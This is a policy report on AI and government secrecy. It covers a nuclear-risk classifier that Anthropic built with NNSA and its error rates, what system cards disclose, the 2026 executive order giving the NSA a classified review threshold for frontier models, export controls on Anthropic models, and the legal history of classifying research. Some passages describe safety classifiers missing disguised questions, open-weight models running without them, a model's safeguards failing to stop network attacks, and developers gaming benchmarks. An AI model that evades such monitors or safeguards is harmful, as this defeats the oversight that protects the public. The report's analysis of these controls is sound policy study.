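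The real number of false alarms is probably far below 40,000 per million conversations, because most people ask Claude about subjects such as code or recipes, which look nothing like weapons research. If only 1,000 of the million conversations touched on nuclear subjects, and all the false alarms came from those, a 4% rate would produce 40. Outsiders don't know how many conversations touch on nuclear subjects or how many false alarms there are.

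Anthropic reported that, with real users, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations about the news when events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic concluded that the classifier worked well outside the laboratory, but gave no error rates for real conversations. The August 2025 figures appear to be the only ones Anthropic has published.

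The detection rate is even harder to judge. The test prompts were developed from NNSA's examples and the classifier from NNSA's list, so the test mostly shows that the classifier learned what NNSA had described, but a real spy would disguise the questions. Anthropic cannot count the dangerous conversations its classifier missed unless it has some other way of finding them.

### What system cards disclose

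AI companies publish a "system card" for most major models, describing how they tested the model. Anthropic's cards say much more about biology than about nuclear weapons. Its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, for example, described 33 questions about biological weapons. Anthropic would have been concerned if the model had beaten experts on more than 80% of them, but it did so on 17 of the 33. The company warned that the human grading was unreliable.

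Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives similar detail. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Two chemistry experts rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero out of four. A biologist who reads this can dispute the threshold or ask why the experts disagreed so much. The card has no section on nuclear weapons, so it contains no nuclear results for a physicist to question.

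Anthropic explained in several of its 2025 system cards that it runs no nuclear tests of its own and that NNSA gives it only high-level results and guidance, which Anthropic does not publish. So Anthropic, like the public, does not see the full evidence when it decides whether to release a model. In early 2025, OpenAI published scores on nuclear and radiological questions, but it wrote the tests using only unclassified information, so they can show that a model knows textbook material but not whether it can go beyond it.

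Outsiders cannot always check published scores. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest results in an earlier card. Some of these results depend on Anthropic's internal tools, very large computing budgets or settings unavailable to customers. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. A company could remove many of these obstacles, but it cannot declassify NNSA's results.

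### Do chatbots add to nuclear risk?

Sceptics can also cite Phillips' design to argue that if a student could design a bomb from public sources in 1976, a chatbot may add little to what a library offers, and that nobody can build the weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. This is a good argument about terrorists, who would struggle to get the material, but a weaker one about a government that can enrich uranium but whose engineers are stuck on a particular problem, because a design on paper leaves most of the manufacturing unsolved.

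A model trained on public text may work out secrets that nobody told it, or connect facts that no author had put together. This is a reply to sceptics who might also argue that such a model has no secrets to leak, so NNSA would be testing for something that cannot happen. Biden's memorandum warned that AI systems had already extracted "previously inaccessible insight" from redacted and anonymised data. The risk also changes with each model, so any conclusion NNSA reached about Claude 3 Sonnet is weak evidence about Mythos 5.1, which is far better at scientific reasoning.

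The public cannot settle this disagreement, because the best evidence is NNSA's record of what the models told its staff. NNSA has some reason to withhold even a one-line verdict. If it announced that one model was harmless and then said nothing about the next, people would draw conclusions from the silence. If it announced that a model had given a dangerous answer, it would tell attackers which model to use. The second reason mostly disappears once the company has withdrawn the model and fixed the problem in its successors.

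Without that record, outsiders have to trust Anthropic and NNSA, which both benefit from reporting success. Anthropic announced the pilot a week after launching a partnership to offer Claude to US intelligence agencies. NNSA has less reason to make Claude look good, because it would be failing its own mission if weapons secrets leaked, but the published figures come from Anthropic.

Even a perfect classifier protects only the services that run it. Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool. But anyone who downloads a model with published weights can run it without a classifier.

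The arrangement is also voluntary and depends on good relations between the company and the government. In February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to PBS, in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. The Energy Department then began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology, according to Salem, in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. In June, Anthropic was still working with intelligence agencies to test highly sensitive government computer systems, where its Mythos model found weaknesses within hours, according to Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. It is unclear whether the nuclear tests continued.

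## The classified US threshold for reviewing new AI models

By spring 2026 the US government was testing models from most of the leading American developers. On 5 May CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, bringing the total to five developers.

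CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with few or no safeguards, so that testers could measure what a model can do rather than how often it refuses. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Staff from other agencies can take part through a taskforce whose members include the Defense and Energy Departments and the NSA, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The NSA was therefore already involved as one of several agencies in a civilian programme, and four weeks later President Trump gave it a much larger role.

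### The procedure in the executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave three agencies 60 days to build a review system for models with advanced cyber capabilities: the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this procedure:

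1. The agencies develop a "classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of how well a model can carry out cyber operations.
2. They determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes this determination after consulting other officials.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
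5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access to help them protect critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, although news reports often describe them as the period before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before everyone else, so it could take much longer than 30 days to reach the public without violating the order.

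The order is also less strict about secrecy than most summaries suggest. It describes the benchmarking process as "classified" but does not separately require the threshold to be secret. In practice the threshold is classified too, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". It is slightly unclear whether the NSA director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model.

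The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that the head of an intelligence agency makes the final decision, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. CISA might have been a counterweight, but the Trump administration has cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models.

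The final clause of section 3 provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause only prevents officials from citing section 3 as authority for a licence. They keep every power they have under other laws, including export-control law. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that felt coerced could not sue under the clause.

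### From June to December

The government began intervening in model releases before the new system existed. Official documents or visible events confirm some of what it did, but reports of other actions rely on anonymous sources.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| By 9 June | Officials tell CAISI to stop publishing its reviews | Unnamed sources |
| Mid-June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls on two Anthropic models | The models' withdrawal, and a letter from the commerce secretary that reporters saw |
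| By 25 June | The White House asks OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 | An unnamed source and a reported staff memo |
| By 1 August | The agencies finish the voluntary framework | An unnamed White House official |
| 4 August | Officials brief companies on the framework but do not plan to publish it | Unnamed sources; it was still unpublished on 10 September |
| By 27 August | The NSA's deputy director wants access to "all" models | The official's own remarks |
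| 6 December | News that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models | No source given |

The government's most forceful action was against Anthropic. In mid-June the Commerce Department's export-control office sent the company a directive covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most capable models, according to 高 (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The government cut off access to Mythos for foreigners, including some of its inventors, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and Anthropic suspended both models. Some NSA analysts also learned that they would lose access to Mythos, a person familiar with the matter told Defense One (2026).

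By 29 June Mythos was back on a limited basis. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written in a letter, quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) says the shutdown lasted nineteen days. It certainly happened, because customers lost the models, but the reasons are less clear. The administration cited national security. Shortly before the August briefing, five Democratic senators were still asking it to justify the decision.

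While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to a small set of government-approved partners, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The source explained that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI released the model more widely on 9 July, about two weeks later.

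Neither case was a review under the framework, which the agencies had not yet finished. They completed it by the 1 August deadline, but the government has chosen not to publish it. A White House official told Axios that although the framework was unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". An agency would therefore need a ground other than classification to refuse a request for it under FOIA, the law that lets anyone request government records.

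Outsiders know the framework's contents mainly from people whom officials briefed on 4 August. These people told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and "national security risks", but does not clearly define either term. During the review, the developer must store the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. The review may also extend beyond cyber capabilities, the subject of the order. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, officials told executives that it would check whether models could help make biological weapons.

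The choice of trusted partners is just as opaque. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, wrote in early August that roughly 100 organisations had access and that the government had published no criteria for choosing them. Later that month, according to DiMolfetta, the NSA's deputy director went further than the order by seeking access to "all" models but did not name the participating companies.

VandeHei's December report that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models is the most important of these claims and has the least support. He gives no number, names no model and describes no source. He may partly mean the two models that the government made Anthropic withdraw in June. But he also writes that the NSA scrutinises and occasionally slows unreleased models more than the public knows, which suggests there were other cases. He attributes the rejections to the administration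 as a whole, so the NSA may not have made them. On the same day, according to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026), Reuters reported that the NSA was considering requiring clearances for AI researchers who work on cryptography.

### What CAISI has published since June

The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported on 9 June that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

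Two members of Congress objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House on 26 June asking it to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He welcomed the NSA's expertise but argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August asking why CAISI had lost two directors between April and July, why it had removed documents about its agreements with companies, and why officials had blocked its reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Both letters rely on press reports, including the Journal's, so neither independently confirms the halt.

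CAISI did publish at least two substantial assessments in July. One was a 21-page report on GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The other, which it wrote with the UK AI Security Institute, covered the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Both models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

In the joint assessment's simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed. CAISI reported that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack. The two agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

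So if officials did order a halt, it was partial or brief. They may have meant it to cover only American companies' models. Khanna describes another restriction, citing press reports that CAISI no longer publishes findings on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda, although the administration, in its own AI plan, had told CAISI to study this.

The Kimi K3 assessment also weakens the security argument for hiding test scores. The agencies published detailed results for a model that any criminal can download and whose safeguards had failed. A closed model's score would be less useful to criminals, since the company can monitor and block its users. However, spies could still use the score of an unreleased model.

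Published results also help people judge claims that affect policy. In late June, Axios reported that Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models in two security evaluations, which would leave little point in restricting only the American ones. A few weeks later, the joint assessment found that Kimi K3 was well behind. The tests may have measured different things, but readers can compare them only because the results were published.

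### How a voluntary scheme can bind

A developer that declines a review breaks no law, though it may still feel unable to decline. The argument that the scheme is binding in practice has three premises:

1. The government can hurt a company by other legal means.
2. Companies have reason to fear that it will do so if they refuse.
3. The harm would be worse than the review.

The Anthropic shutdown established the first premise. The second is an inference, since the administration cited national security and did not accuse Anthropic of refusing a review. But a company deciding whether to cooperate does not need proof, because it has seen the government take two leading models off the market within weeks of signing an order that disclaimed any licensing power. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider how this episode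 affects companies' compliance.

The third premise is plausible even though the shutdown lasted 19 days and a review can take 30. A review delays a launch but gives the company time to prepare for it, whereas a shutdown takes a product away from customers who already depend on it, without warning and for an unknown length of time.

Several observers have reached the same conclusion. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that companies have no room to refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". De Mooy adds that companies can also benefit by advertising that their models passed the review.

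SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* argues that the practical stakes are limited until Congress makes review a condition for selling to the government or exporting. This is right about the formal law, but the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic without waiting for Congress, so a developer cannot safely treat review and export permission as separate.

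If VandeHei's report is accurate, it is stronger evidence than any of these opinions. Nobody can "reject" a model under a purely advisory scheme. Section 3 gives nobody the power to impose a refusal, so either the companies accepted the refusals anyway or officials relied on some other power.

The uncertainty is worst for companies just below the leaders. A small company that is building a closed model close to the state of the art and did not attend the August briefing cannot look up the threshold. It can ask the government whether its model is covered, but it does not know what obligations it would take on by joining. People familiar with the briefing told Semafor that such companies might stay out for this reason. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t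 publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials did invite some smaller companies. Many developers with less advanced models will probably never need a review.

Open-weight models are exempt from review, including Kimi K3 and many other Chinese models. An American company could avoid review by publishing its model's weights, but a company that sells access to a closed model would lose far more by giving it away than by waiting 30 days. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, officials told companies in August that they were considering extending the framework to open models. Such a review would have to come before release, since nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded.

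### Reasons for keeping the rules secret

The administration has explained why it wants to review models but has said little about why the rules should be secret. A source told Axios in June that the newest models were so powerful that officials wanted to be sure the companies had adequate safeguards. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private.

The startup founder Siméon Campos gave Axios one possible reason for the secrecy, which is that developers might "game" the government's benchmarks to avoid regulation. This is a good reason to hide the test questions and perhaps the exact threshold. It does not apply to the rest of the framework, such as how long a review lasts, who conducts it and how a company can dispute the result, because knowing these rules would not help anyone cheat.

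A column in Semafor defends the secrecy more broadly. The columnist concedes that nobody would accept secret tests for medicines or cars, but compares AI today to aviation in the 1920s, when people were still learning how to fly safely. He argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so the government has no reliable safety standard to hide. He thinks the review's real purpose is to give the government advance notice of what is coming. That could help it with both cyberattacks and defence, and it would want to keep that work private anyway.

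The column is right that a published standard could give false assurance. An agency that announced a model had "passed" might lead customers to trust it more than the tests justified. But the agency could publish its rules and label them provisional. Aviation also became safer partly because investigators published the causes of crashes, so the comparison supports openness at least as well as secrecy. (The cost of secrecy to science is a larger subject.)

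The argument about offensive uses is stronger, but it covers only part of what the government withholds. If testers discover that a model can break into a particular kind of system, the NSA has an obvious reason to keep the finding from foreign governments, but no similar reason to hide the length of a review or the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

The head start also adds to the NSA's conflict of interest as both a spy agency and a defender. The review can give it a powerful hacking tool up to a month before the trusted partners get it. The NSA could use that time to find software flaws, then either warn the people who need to fix them or keep the flaws secret. The order creates a clearinghouse to find flaws and coordinate repairs, and the NSA is among the agencies that Treasury must consult. Outsiders cannot tell how much of what the NSA learns from a model will reach the clearinghouse.

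### Public thresholds and secret tests

For decades, De Mooy writes, US export controls have used published thresholds for products with both civilian and military uses, such as encryption key length or computer performance, while the government has kept its methods of assessment classified. A manufacturer could compare its product with the published number to work out its obligations. De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models and keep some technical details secret, but thinks it could publish a similar threshold for AI.

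The comparison is imperfect because an engineer chooses an encryption product's key length before anyone builds the product, while a developer has to test a model to learn how well it can hack. A published threshold score of, say, 60% would be of little use to a developer that could not run the test, and if the agencies published the test too, developers could train their models on it.

The government could avoid this problem by publishing a simpler measure and using it only to decide which models to test. The usual choice is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An earlier federal threshold and California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill, both used 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵, a threshold ten times lower that covers more models. Developers can calculate a model's training compute before training starts.

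Compute is a crude measure of danger. De Mooy notes that better algorithms can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, that a little extra training can change what a finished model can do, and that developers can plan to stay just under the threshold. But a crude measure is acceptable if it is only used to select models for testing. If a harmless model is selected, the secret test can clear it, and the developer loses some time. Missing a dangerous model is worse, so officials would need to set the threshold fairly low, revise it often, and keep the power to review models below it.

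The agencies could also describe the threshold in words, as they described Kimi K3's abilities when they reported that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own. For example, the rule could cover any model able to break into a well-defended network without human help. Most developers could then judge roughly whether their models were covered, and hackers would learn nothing from it. Developers whose models were near the threshold could still ask the government for a ruling, as the order already allows.

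The Anthropic shutdown relied on export controls but departed from this tradition. De Mooy writes that the company's customers lost an important supplier through a decision with no published criteria and no defined path for reinstatement.

Classifying the threshold does not prevent gaming by the developers with the most capable models, although officials could argue that publishing even a rough threshold would make gaming easier. Officials can share their assessments with these developers, and a company that submits several models and learns which ones are covered can estimate the threshold. The secrecy is more effective against smaller developers and the public, who have far fewer ways to influence a model's score.

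## Whether AI research itself can be made secret by law

The review threshold and the test questions are government information, so officials can make them secret by marking them. The order on classification generally doesn't cover a training method that a company or university develops with its own money. To keep such a method secret, officials would need a power that binds people who have never held a clearance or promised secrecy. Congress has created such a power for one subject, nuclear weapons.

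### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, defines Restricted Data as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy. The Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) calls such data "Born Classified" because it is secret from the start and stays secret unless an authorised official releases it. By 1997 officials had released almost everything about energy production.

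The media lawyer James Goodale (1979) pointed out in *'Born Classified'* that, under this law, the government need not show that anyone leaked the information or that any official had classified it. The government must show only that the information meets the law's definition and that the person disclosing it intends to injure the United States or has "reason to believe" that the disclosure will injure it or help a foreign country. An offender can go to prison, and the attorney general can ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

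The law may already apply to some AI models as well as to their answers. Zhang and Henderson, writing for CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, argue that if users can retrieve bomb-design information from a model's published weights, the weights might be Restricted Data. A developer that had publicly warned about this danger would find it harder to deny that it had "reason to believe" the information could do harm.

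The definition of Restricted Data covers only nuclear subjects. A paper on making language models reason better falls outside it, even if a model trained that way could later help design a warhead.

### The Progressive case

In February 1979 The Progressive, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the Energy Department an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland and asked it to check the technical details. Morland had used public sources and interviews to work out how a hydrogen bomb operates. He and his editors wanted to show that secrecy about the bomb protected little and prevented informed debate. The department replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

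On 26 March a federal judge barred the magazine from publishing the disputed material until a full trial. In his opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), he wrote that he knew of no earlier case in which an American court had stopped a publication in this way. He did not think the article would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he found that it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get the bomb sooner. The physicist Hans Bethe had sworn that the central ideas did not appear in the public literature. Scattered pieces were public, but Morland had needed skill to recognise the relevant ones and put them together.

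Warren then compared the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct that error, whereas wrongly allowing publication might help to bring about a nuclear war, which could not be undone. He also saw no reason the public needed construction details to debate nuclear secrecy.

The defendants soon found that two government reports on the bomb had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years, after officials declassified them by mistake. One contained all three concepts that the government called the essential secret. In June Warren kept the injunction in place anyway. He could not tell whether foreign agents had read the reports, and he ruled that an accidental release did not put them in the public domain.

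The injunction failed a few months later because it bound only the magazine and its writers. In September a Wisconsin newspaper, the Press Connection, printed a letter by an amateur researcher that covered similar ground. The government then dropped the case, as Mark and Scher (2025) recount in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study of how the United States could restrict dangerous AI. The Progressive published Morland's article in November. No higher court had ruled, so nobody knows whether the Constitution lets Congress make a private person's own ideas secret.

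The lawsuit itself created an attention hazard by revealing that there was a secret to find, and newspapers began looking for it while the case was still going on. This doesn't show that the article was harmless. Warren feared that some country might get the bomb a few years early, and outsiders could hardly detect such an effect.

### Patents, exports and research money

Officials have other ways to restrict private research, but each leaves a large gap.

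| Legal tool | What it can restrict | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | Disclosure of nuclear weapons information by anyone | Every other subject |
| Invention secrecy order | Disclosure or use of an invention by someone who applies for a patent | Inventions that nobody tries to patent |
| Export controls on technical data | Sharing controlled technology abroad, or with foreigners in the United States | Most openly published research |
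| Condition attached to funding | Publication by researchers who accept the money | Research that somebody else pays for |

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies issue secrecy orders that block a patent and forbid the inventor to publish or use the invention. Officials have imposed hundreds of these orders on cryptography over the decades, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a legal commentary. The act is a weak tool for AI because a company that wants to protect a training method can keep it as a trade secret instead of applying for a patent.

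Export controls reach further, because US law treats telling a foreign colleague about controlled technology as an export, even in the same American office. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign. Until 1996 the government also used arms-export rules to restrict cryptography. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued over the requirement to get a licence before publishing his encryption program, Snuffle. A district court agreed in 1996 that the program was a form of speech. An appeals court later distinguished between code that people read and code that only instructs a machine, but the case ended without a binding precedent.

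Mark and Scher conclude from such cases that the First Amendment's protections for speech and the press probably cover training algorithms but not model weights. Researchers write and discuss algorithms, whereas nobody communicates by reading billions of numerical weights. If this is right, the government can control a finished model much more easily than the ideas behind it. The export controls of June 2026 applied to two of Anthropic's models, but the company could still publish papers.

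The main rule for government-funded research is a directive that President Reagan signed in September 1985, known as NSDD-189. The Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology, and some officials wanted tighter control of university science. But a study by the National Academy of Sciences had found that universities and open publication contributed little to the losses. The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), therefore left the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". It defined fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. If national security requires control, the funding agency must classify the work. It should decide whether to do so before awarding the grant, which lets a university that refuses secret work turn the money down.

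The Defense Department has repeated this policy in later memos, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but its protection is limited. It covers only federally funded research and excludes proprietary work, so it doesn't protect a scientist at OpenAI. It also allows restrictions under "applicable U.S. Statutes", which include the export-control laws. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned soon after the signing that the directive contained a loophole. COGR, an association of research universities, later complained that the government had applied arms-export rules to basic space research, forcing professors to choose staff by citizenship.

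The current administration is adding conditions that apply more to researchers than to their results. Its August 2026 science strategy calls for automated security vetting of research proposals and continuous monitoring of funded projects, according to Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026). These measures could discourage some collaborations, but they do not make the findings secret.

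### The case for a nuclear-style law

Supporters of classifying AI research argue that a few discoveries could help people build systems as dangerous as weapons of mass destruction. A discovery on paper can spread much faster than a data centre, and nobody can withdraw it once it is out. Companies and universities also gain money or prestige from publishing, so they may not withhold findings voluntarily. Supporters therefore want a law that makes the most dangerous findings secret wherever they arise, as the Atomic Energy Act does for bomb designs. Mark and Scher compare AI chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science.

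They find two legal obstacles. The president could not create such a system alone, because the Supreme Court now expects clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. No existing law gives that permission for AI research. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for his 2023 order on AI, exists to secure supplies for national defence, not to suppress knowledge.

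Even with a new law, the agency in charge might be too slow. Ordinary rulemaking can involve two White House reviews of up to 90 days each, with 30 to 60 days of public comment in between. The process can therefore take seven or eight months, and developers may have moved on to other methods by then. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from much of this procedure, but that would also remove the public's main chance to object to a badly written definition.

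The First Amendment is a harder obstacle, because Congress cannot waive it. An order that forbids publication in advance is a "prior restraint", which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Under the test that Mark and Scher take from that case, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, and labelling a paper as classified is not enough.

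AI research varies greatly in how well it would meet this standard:

- A working attack on the encryption that protects the internet might pass. Thieves could use it at once, and nobody could protect messages that spies had already recorded.
- A method that halves the cost of training a model would probably fail. The harm would come only after somebody with a data centre had used the method, the resulting model had proved dangerous, and someone had misused it or lost control of it.
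- A paper on removing a model's refusals is harder to judge. Criminals could use it on any model with published weights, but developers need the same paper to build better safeguards.

Warren's reasoning would help the government's case over the training method, because he accepted that saving a rival country time could be irreparable harm. But he could rely on a specific law, and the weapon's effects were well known. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet shown comparable destructive power, and they doubted that a court would silence researchers over a speculative danger, even an existential one.

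The government could threaten to prosecute researchers after they publish instead of asking a judge to stop them. The threat might deter most authors without being tested in court. Prosecutors rarely bring such cases, partly because a public trial can reveal more secrets. The government could also avoid most of these problems by hiring the researchers or funding their work. It would then own or control the findings, and the ordinary classification rules would apply.

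### How far AI resembles nuclear physics

The difficulty of building a bomb reinforced nuclear secrecy. A country that learned how a bomb worked still needed plutonium or enriched uranium, and the factories that make them are expensive and hard to hide. Most American weapons scientists worked in a few fenced government laboratories. The government controlled the materials and employed these scientists, so it did not depend on the secrecy law alone.

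AI developers control their ideas much less tightly. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study based partly on the judgments of 20 experts, found that important methods exist in code, documents, chat messages and employees' memories, and lists 44 ways to steal or leak them. Participants thought that someone could give away even the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in a conversation at a party. Staff who change jobs take such ideas with them.

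A company could still make theft much harder. But to resist the most capable governments, it might need the kind of isolation and vetting that former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner proposed, along with limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to change how researchers work. They also think some of the measures would need government help.

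The comparison with nuclear weapons is stronger in one respect, because a thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use a stolen training method, much as a bomb-maker needs plutonium. Secrecy could therefore slow a rival that has the chips but lacks the ideas, though the rival may find the ideas itself. In testimony to a Senate committee, Toner (2026) called Chinese AI scientists "genuinely innovative" and warned against assuming that their progress rests only on theft.

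The Energy Department's 1997 review explains why some secrets last longer than others. An enemy cannot deduce a shipping date, because somebody chose it, but any skilled investigator can discover a fact of nature, so secrecy can only delay that. Facts that take an unusual experiment to discover, such as a nuclear explosion, may stay secret for a long time. By this reasoning, the results of a very large training run are easier to protect than a trick that a student could test on a rented computer.

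The delay may also be short. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. On that trend, a secret method that halves the computing needed for training is worth roughly eight months of ordinary progress. This might matter in a close race, but it is far less than the decades for which governments have protected bomb designs.

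A classification law would also have to define what is secret, which is much harder for AI than for bombs. A 2017 paper described a way to train models from human judgments of their behaviour, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The method made models better behaved and also far more useful, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite it as one that would have given a thief a lasting advantage. The paper was both safety research and a capability advance, so an official reviewing it in 2017 would have had to choose between sharing it and hiding it.

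### When scientists held back voluntarily

Scientists have sometimes agreed to withhold results when no law required it. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and several colleagues in the United States kept important nuclear papers out of the journals, including one reporting that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. A historian whom Mark and Scher quote thinks the German programme might have gone very differently if its scientists had seen the American result. The physicists who withheld their papers were few and feared the same enemy, and the government soon took over the work and made the secrecy official.

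#### Cryptography papers from 1981

Cryptographers were more divided over secrecy. In the late 1970s university researchers began to publish powerful new codes, which the NSA feared would make foreign messages harder to read. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, but lifted it within months after protests. The NSA's director then proposed talks with the universities. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, which the researchers could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

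Many researchers did send in their papers, and the arrangement lasted for years, partly because it required so little of them. Its weakness became clear in 1989. At the NSA's request, Xerox agreed not to publish a paper by its cryptographer Ralph Merkle on two new ciphers, but John Gilmore, a programmer and campaigner, obtained a copy and posted it on the internet.

The scheme probably helped to reduce conflict between the NSA and the universities. There is little public evidence that it kept a dangerous result from an enemy, though a successful request to withhold a paper would have left few traces. Open research in cryptography grew and produced much of what now protects online banking and private messages. If the NSA had been able to forbid publication, the public might have waited much longer for these tools.

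#### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US government had helped fund the research but had not classified it, so under NSDD-189 officials could only ask for restraint. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government, recommended that the journals Science and Nature publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments.

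The board reversed itself at the end of March 2012, voting unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 to support Fouchier's. By then the teams had explained that the altered viruses were less deadly to ferrets than many people had assumed. Health officials also wanted to know which mutations to look for in wild viruses, and nobody had found a practical way to send the details only to those who needed them. Both papers were out in full by June. The Dutch government had meanwhile made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could publish, a stronger legal tool than the United States had used.

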